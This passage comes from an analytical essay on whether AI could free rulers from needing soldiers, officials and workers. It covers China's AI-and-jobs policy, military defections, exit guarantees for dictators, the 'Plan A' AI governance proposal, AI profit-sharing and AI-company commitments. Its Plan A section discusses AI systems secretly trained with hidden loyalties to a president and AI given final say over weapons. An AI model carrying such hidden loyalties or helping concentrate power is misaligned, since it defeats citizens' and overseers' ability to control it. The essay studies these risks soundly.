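AI also creates work for officials. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required large platforms to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion, and to update them when the algorithm changes. Officials have to read these filings. Yet many of China's local governments can't pay their officials in full. Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that some used to guarantee civil servants six months' wages a year and try for eight, but now guarantee three and try for six. If these officials were dispensable, the governments could have dismissed them instead.

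Technicians are getting more important, at least for now. Surveillance models need frequent retraining because people keep changing their behaviour, and AI agents still fail at much of the engineering needed to maintain AI systems. Technicians have less leverage, though, when a ruler can choose among many suppliers. About 1,100 firms won at least one of the Chinese police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied, so a firm that refused to update its software would soon lose the work to another.

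Production still needs workers, even in China, which installs more robots than any other country. According to an official figure in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), more than 30% of manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan a year (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Adoption could mean anything from one inspection camera to a whole assembly line. Stephen G. cites a clothing manufacturer whose automated line stands idle because it costs too much to start up and his experienced workers make better clothes.

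### Soldiers who did not shoot

All these people can obstruct a ruler, but soldiers and police can end his rule in a day. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. The authorities had assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had set aside extra blood. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The acting local party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin, got no clear instructions and told the police to hold back. The next week's march was much larger, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

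In the Philippines in February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election he had rigged. His defence minister and a senior general rebelled with a few hundred soldiers, who could not have held out for long alone. The Catholic archbishop of Manila asked people to protect them, and hundreds of thousands filled the road outside their camps. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped in front of the crowd and turned back. A marine colonel with artillery aimed at one camp kept finding reasons not to fire, and a helicopter squadron ordered to attack it landed inside and joined the rebels. Marcos fled four days after the rebellion began.

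Refusal also spread between units in Moscow in August 1991. The special forces officers would not storm Boris Yeltsin's building, a tank commander moved his tanks to defend it, and the deputy interior minister kept his troops away. No commander wanted to shoot Russians for a government that might fall within days.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan measured how much such refusals matter in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times as likely to succeed if security forces defected, meaning they stopped carrying out the government's orders on a large scale. That number must refer to odds, not probabilities, so a campaign with a 30% chance of success without defections would have about a 95% chance with them.

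Defections and success probably go together partly because soldiers are more willing to desert a ruler who already seems likely to fall. In their later book, Chenoweth and Stephan found defections in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. The rest succeeded without them, for instance because business leaders or foreign allies stopped supporting the ruler.

Most of these soldiers telephoned for clarification, reported mechanical trouble or waited to see what the next regiment would do, rather than openly defy an order. A machine that received a valid order would not stall in any of these ways.

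### What armed machines can do so far

No government appears to have put down a mass protest with weapons that chose their own targets. Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it, and in January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived by relying on men who were willing to fire live ammunition at protesters, including foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say more than 30,000 people may have died.

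Robot attacks still take many people, as the war in Ukraine shows. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only drones and ground robots. People steered the machines from a distance, and others had to repair them, charge them and decide where to send them. Clearing a city is even harder to do with robots, because the government usually wants to arrest people and hold buildings as well as kill.

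A ruler doesn't need full automation, however, to get around soldiers who refuse orders. Suppose he has 10,000 soldiers and only 500 of them would fire on a crowd. If clearing the capital takes 2,000, he can't do it. But if drones reduce that to 200, he can pick the most loyal 200 and send everyone else home. Rulers already do something like this without AI when they bring in troops from distant provinces or, as in Iran, from abroad.

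Distance may also make refusal less likely, since a drone operator in an office does not have to walk past the people he is about to shoot. But the helicopter crews in Manila changed sides despite their distance. Speed and routine could do more than distance to reduce refusals. Lavender, an Israeli system that Sania and colleagues also studied, marks people as possible military targets. In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted intelligence officers saying they had often spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike. Israel's military disputed this account. If the officers' account is accurate, they could have refused each time but had little time to find a reason to.

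AI has so far done very little to reduce rulers' dependence on soldiers and police, though this dependence limits rulers less than the number of people in uniform suggests. The largest change would come when a few hundred people could operate enough machines to control a capital, which could happen well before the machines can operate without people.

### Why China's leaders worry about jobs

China is one of the two leading countries in AI, and its government has spent more than a decade buying police AI. Yet its leaders still seem to care a good deal about taxi drivers who lose their jobs. They would have little reason to care if machines had already freed them from worrying about their people.

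In 2024, the technology company Baidu began expanding its driverless taxi service in the city of Wuhan. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods, and the complaint spread across Chinese social media. According to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026), the authorities then spent several months holding up approvals for Baidu's new vehicles and its expansion into more cities. An industry representative told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had also limited its use of delivery robots because the government wanted to protect Meituan's millions of couriers.

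The dispute seems to have changed officials' minds about AI and jobs. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan this, he reports in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. He also asked about a dozen such people to rank seven risks from AI. Jobs came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, though he calls the exercise very unscientific. One person told him that Wuhan's drivers had gone on a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and then cancelling, but he found no record of it.

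Higher officials have also shown concern. Semafor relays a Wall Street Journal report that a vice premier was "shaken" when China's largest employers warned him what AI could do to their workforces. On 23 October 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment with 18 tasks. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, the guidelines call for careful control of how widely and quickly AI spreads in labour-intensive industries, with priority given to using it in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. They also call for companies to give workers notice. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, describes an "unemployment buffer period" in which a company would help staff retrain or find other work before AI replaced them.

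This is the first time such a senior body has called so plainly for a slowdown, according to Sinification's *China’s AI Jobs Problem*, but the government still wants AI to spread. It aims for AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Companies can also get round the protections. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised in December 2025, an arbitrator ruled that AI taking over an employee's work was not valid grounds for dismissing him, and ordered the company to pay him about $114,000. But employers can avoid such rulings by using short contracts or not replacing people who leave. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) found that firms were cutting jobs quietly to avoid mass layoffs.

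The government may also be cautious for economic reasons. Unemployed people spend less, and China already has weak demand and falling prices. Youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2025 and was still 16.9% in March 2026. An economic planner with no fear of protest might want to slow down layoffs in those conditions, but would have had little reason to freeze robotaxi permits after an online argument in one city. Scanlon and Sheehan both think the Party is especially sensitive to collective action, which fits the Wuhan case better.

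The government could instead pay people who lose their jobs, but Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism", and the money would be hard to find. Between 2016 and 2020, the central government set aside ¥100 billion for about 1.3 million coal workers who lost their jobs, or roughly ¥77,000 each. Paying ten million office workers the same amount each would cost ¥770 billion. Local governments had to contribute similar sums for the coal workers, and many local governments can no longer afford to.

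China's leaders probably fear protests by workers who have lost their jobs more than strikes. A driver whose passengers have switched to robotaxis gains nothing by striking, but he can still stand outside the city government with a thousand others. Police AI is meant to counter this kind of protest.

### Signs that the dependence is ending

| What the ruler needs | Need for willing people in late 2026 | What would show a further change |
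|---|---|---|
| Information | Falling for tracking known opponents, still high for learning what people really think | Fewer protests that surprise the police, with fewer informers and officers |
| Administration | Falling where officials approve whatever the software proposes | Officials overrule the software less often, even when it is wrong |
| Force | High | One operator controls far more armed machines, or a government clears a crowd without sending anyone |
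| Technical upkeep | High, and growing as states buy more systems | Systems keep working for months after their engineers stop |
| Production | High | A strike costs less output per day |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. If officials overrule the software less often, the software may have improved. An auditor could check by slipping in cases that are plainly wrong, such as an arrest warrant for a man who died last year, and counting how many the officials approve. Few autocrats would publish the results, but courts and police forces in democracies could run the same test.

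Researchers could also repeat the weather study with newer data to test whether surveillance has become much stronger. If bad weather and police AI now have hardly any effect because nobody protests in any weather, then it has, but not if people still protest in fine weather despite ten years of police AI purchases.

China's employment policy may give an earlier sign than any of these. If the government let robotaxis and delivery robots spread freely while youth unemployment was still rising, it might be doing so because it was falling behind the United States and felt it had no choice. But if it also offered drivers and couriers no new payments and put no extra police on the streets, its leaders would probably have stopped fearing those workers.

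## Arrangements that could make giving up power safe and binding

Drivers and couriers in China have bargaining power as long as the country's leaders fear them. But even a ruler who wanted a deal would have to trust that leaving was safe, and everyone else would have to trust that he could not take power back. Solving one of these problems can make the other worse. Myanmar's generals felt safe sharing power because they kept control of the army, and in 2021 they used it to arrest the government's leaders. A ruler who hands over everything, however, has only his successors' promise to leave him alone.

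### Ways to protect a ruler who leaves

An exit guarantee is a promise that rulers who step down will keep their safety, property or some influence. The usual forms are an amnesty, a reserved office, protection for property and a home abroad.

An amnesty, or promise not to prosecute, is easy to grant, but a later government can withdraw it. Argentina's lasted about as long as people feared the army. In 1985 an Argentine court convicted five leaders of the former military junta. Officers mutinied in 1987 to stop further trials, parliament soon exempted most of them from prosecution, and in 1990 a new president pardoned the junta leaders who were still in prison. By 2005 hardly anyone feared another mutiny. The Supreme Court struck down the amnesty laws that year, and the trials began again. Jorge Rafael Videla, who had led the 1976 coup, died in prison in 2013.

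Reserved offices can lose their value even faster. Poland's Communists agreed to the partly free election of 1989 after reserving 65% of the seats in the lower house for themselves and their allied parties. That August the allies changed sides and helped the opposition form a government.

Protection for property often has an end date. The 1979 agreement that ended white rule in what became Zimbabwe reserved 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for white voters for at least seven years. It also largely limited the government to buying farmland from willing sellers for ten years. The government abolished the seats in 1987, and from 2000 it seized most white-owned farms. Ten years of safety might be enough for an ageing dictator, but not for a family that hopes to farm the same land for generations.

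A constitution can combine several of these guarantees. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), Albertus and Menaldo report that about two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under a constitution that the outgoing regime had written. Such constitutions may give the old elite extra seats in the legislature or a veto over amendments, or let the army set its own budget. These rules are harder to undo than an amnesty because opponents have to win power under the rules before they can change them.

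Albertus and Menaldo find that democracies that inherited a constitution from the old regime redistribute less to the poor than democracies that wrote their own. The constitution may not explain the whole difference, since an elite strong enough to write it is probably also strong enough to keep its taxes low. The effects of these constitutions tend to weaken as the old rulers age and die. Chile, for example, abolished its unelected senators in 2005, the year before Pinochet died.

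### Exile after Pinochet's arrest

Exile used to be a fairly dependable way for rulers to escape prosecution. Idi Amin lived in Saudi Arabia until he died in 2003, and no court ever tried him. But when British police arrested Pinochet in 1998, former rulers learned that a foreign court might try them for crimes committed at home, even if their own country had promised not to.

The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric studied how this changed rulers' choices in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018). Before 1998, rulers who had presided over atrocities went into exile about as often as other rulers did. Since then, these rulers, whose departure would help their countries most, have been about six times less likely to go into exile.

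Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, shows why. In 2003 he accepted an offer of safety in Nigeria, which helped to end a civil war. Three years later Nigeria gave him up at the request of Liberia's new president, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Bashar al-Assad still found refuge in Moscow when his regime in Syria fell in December 2024, but few countries are as able as Russia to ignore foreign courts. (The end of the Cold War also left fewer great powers willing to shelter fallen allies, so prosecution may not explain all of the change that Krcmaric found.)

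In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), Krcmaric argues that the risk of prosecution deters rulers from ordering mass killings, which would be a reason for courts not to leave former dictators alone. But the same risk may make rulers who have already committed atrocities fight to the end.

Guarantees against prosecution also prevent victims from seeing perpetrators tried, and victims usually have no say in the decision. South Africa tried to limit this harm by granting amnesty only to people who fully confessed to politically motivated crimes. Its commission received about 7,000 applications and granted around 850. Families learned what had happened to some of the dead, but the state later prosecuted very few of the people refused amnesty.

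If AI replaced the officers who might mutiny on a former ruler's behalf, he could ask to keep a few AI systems as bodyguards. But systems strong enough to hold off the state's AI systems might also be strong enough to attack the state. A foreign host with its own AI systems could protect him with less risk to the country he left.

### Plan A

If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, a former ruler could return to power by regaining control of the AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is the most detailed proposal for preventing any one person from having that control. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan's main measures are slowing research, making AI laboratories more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

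In the scenario in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the United States and China make a deal around 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because neither trusts the other, the two governments would start by tracing an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips, moving them to licensed data centres, and letting each other's inspectors in. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a cheat who hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

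Companies would publish how they train their models, so other companies could copy the methods and catch up. Customers' conversations would stay private, and the finished models would not be free to download. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Lawfare that the leading companies need to be in several countries. If they are all in one country, its government could nationalise them, and then one person would control all the AI.

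Openness is also the plan's main defence against hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a president who secretly orders that AI systems obey him in a constitutional crisis. A government inspector might discover such an order in a company's system, but nobody would be inspecting the government. If everyone could see how each system was trained, rival companies, universities and foreign governments could look for the order. Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredients list on packaged food.

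Kokotajlo told the interviewer that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. He would add honest AI advisers for voters and a ban on superhumanly persuasive AI. In the scenario, voters also press politicians to take reliable lie-detector tests, although he admits that a ruler could instead use the tests to purge officials who might expose him. He claims that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives would, but he does not claim that power would be less concentrated than it is today.

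The plan would make much of the new computing capacity easy to destroy, because otherwise a collapse of the deal would restart the race with far more computers. Kokotajlo guesses that a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times faster, so a final stretch that would have taken a year in 2029 might take five weeks. Each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. America's could be placed in Mongolia and China's in Canada, for instance, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. A critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this.

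Alexander says the plan's citizens' dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. It rises with the country's computing capacity, so everyone would gain from growth. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau thinks the dividend helps sustain the deal, since voters would probably turn against a deal in which they bore the disruption while a few firms took the profits.

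AI systems would get the final say over weapons by about 2040, if researchers can show that the systems are trustworthy. A president would still set policy, but the AI controlling the missiles would refuse an order to carry out a coup. A former president could not use the weapons to return to power, and his successor could not use them against him. This works only if the AI is reliable and the people who wrote its rules did not exempt themselves.

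Plan A's authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. He now thinks the United States should start with regulation at home, which would make a deal with China easier to reach.

### Whether the deal would bind anyone

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains how each side could destroy the other's computers but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American experts want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout and threaten each other before eventually agreeing. The essay argues that treaties are supposed to replace such contests with rules, and that neither government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without those rules.

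Nuclear deterrence has a similar gap, but radar can show fairly clearly whether missiles are coming. With AI, a panel of experts who disagree with each other would have to decide whether the other side was doing something dangerous. A country that depended less on computers might also destroy everyone's computers just to get ahead.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks even open bargaining would be better than a secret race. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign. Séb Krier, another critic, has almost the opposite complaint, that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that Krier has this backwards.

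The people carrying out the plan could also keep the power for themselves. A reader of the essay asked why the organisers of any power-sharing plan would not choose an otherwise identical version in which they keep the power. For example, governments could run the inspections but quietly drop the privacy rules. The plan already guarantees full privacy for only a tiny part of the computing that serves customers. A group of governments has the same commitment problem as a single ruler. A defender of the plan replied that a group that included real democracies would be much less dangerous than one dictator. That is a fair answer about how bad the result would be, but it gives the group no reason to keep its promise.

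The plan might also keep China's rulers in power permanently. They would be equal partners in the deal, which would remove the foreign rivalry that could otherwise weaken them. The AI that guards the weapons would refuse to help with a coup in either country. This would protect elections in the United States, but in China it would protect the Communist Party from one of the main ways autocracies have fallen. Past coups rarely led to democracy, so ruling them out may matter less than it seems, but the plan includes no obvious alternative way to remove the Party.

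A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle, who would have to approve it. Another reader answered that these leaders would be in more danger if the United States built superintelligence first. That danger might persuade them to accept inspectors, but it gives them no reason to accept anything that would let their own citizens remove them. The version of Plan A that China is most likely to sign therefore probably leaves the Communist Party secure.

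Governments could bind themselves more tightly by destroying the means to build AI. Another reader suggested dismantling the most advanced chip factories and their equipment, and estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A, but he worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any.

A government might also prefer to own the AI companies. A comment on the AI Futures Project's site notes that the scenario leaves out a simple government takeover, although many voters dislike these companies and existing US laws would help. After a takeover, Americans would have to rely on other countries' AI programmes to check their own president.

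### Incomes and ownership

A dividend gives people money, but a later ruler could stop paying it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing AI's profits by how much control each would give citizens over the companies, data centres and robots that earn those profits.

| Arrangement | What citizens control | What a ruler would have to do to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
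| Guaranteed income | Only their vote | Stop the payments |
| State investment fund | Their vote, in a state that is also a shareholder | Keep the fund's profits |
| Shares that citizens own | Votes and dividends as shareholders | Confiscate the shares or make them worthless |
| Shares with off-switches | The equipment itself | Disable millions of switches |

Alaska shows how easily a government can cut payments from a state fund. The state pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to $1,022, and the state's highest court upheld his decision. The fund itself was untouched, but residents had no right to its earnings.

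Shares would be harder to take away. A shareholder could go to court, and he could own shares in a foreign company, where his own government could not easily reach them. But in 2008 Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts, worth more than $20 billion, and parliament approved this within about a month. Argentina was a democracy with working courts, and a ruler who controlled the courts could move faster.

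People can also give up shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of Russian industry soon belonged to a few insiders. Trammell and Ho mention a ban on selling as a possible safeguard.

Off-switches are an extreme version of ownership in which each citizen would own a particular machine and could shut it down. Trammell and Ho include them mainly to show what physical control would mean. If a third of citizens shut down their machines at once, a third of production would stop, much as in a general strike. A ruler could not end this by changing a law, but he could send robots to remove the switches one district at a time. An angry owner could also shut down equipment that a hospital needed. Trammell and Ho compare the idea to the American Founders'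 belief that widespread gun ownership protects everyone from oppression. Von Knebel found little evidence for that belief.

They also accept that a guaranteed income might last without any such safeguard, as pensions do now. Ownership would at least delay a ruler whom voters can no longer remove, and it would help most if the shares were held abroad and he still needed other countries' goodwill.

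American politicians and AI executives increasingly agree that the public should get a share of AI's profits. Saunders reports in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told fellow billionaires to support a good tax on AI now or get a bad one "designed by a mob". Bernie Sanders wants the major AI companies to put half of their stock into a government fund. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, objects that such proposals leave the shares with the government and do not explain how citizens would own any. In Trammell and Ho's terms, these proposals stop at the state fund, which a later president could redirect.

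### Promises by AI companies

The heads of AI companies do not need an amnesty to retire, so for them the main question is whether anyone else can hold them to a promise. Under the Windfall Clause, an early proposal, companies would commit in advance to sharing profits if AI made them extremely rich. Valenti says in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the proposal has mostly gone unused.

OpenAI went further than most companies in restricting itself, and then removed some of the restrictions. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a business whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, under the control of the non-profit's board. The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of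 the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had a clear legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without the people who wanted him to stay. (If AI had been doing their work, their threat would have counted for much less.)

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that ended the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business and the right to appoint the business's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after obtaining safety commitments. Their involvement may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because OpenAI cannot dismiss them.

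The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. They could remove executives who ignored the company's stated purpose. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without its members' consent. The trust therefore protects the public better from a reckless chief executive than from investors who agree with one another.

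Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a reason to change the policy, since stopping alone might let a less careful company take the lead. But a pause was likely to set the company back most when competitors were close behind, so the new policy removes the promise in the situation where people would most want to rely on it.

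Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 1,000 people at AI companies had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other governments. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies are to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter. An auditor could embarrass a company that broke its word, and directors might find a written warning harder to ignore. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it. Nothing in it prevents a president from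 using the companies' systems to stay in power.
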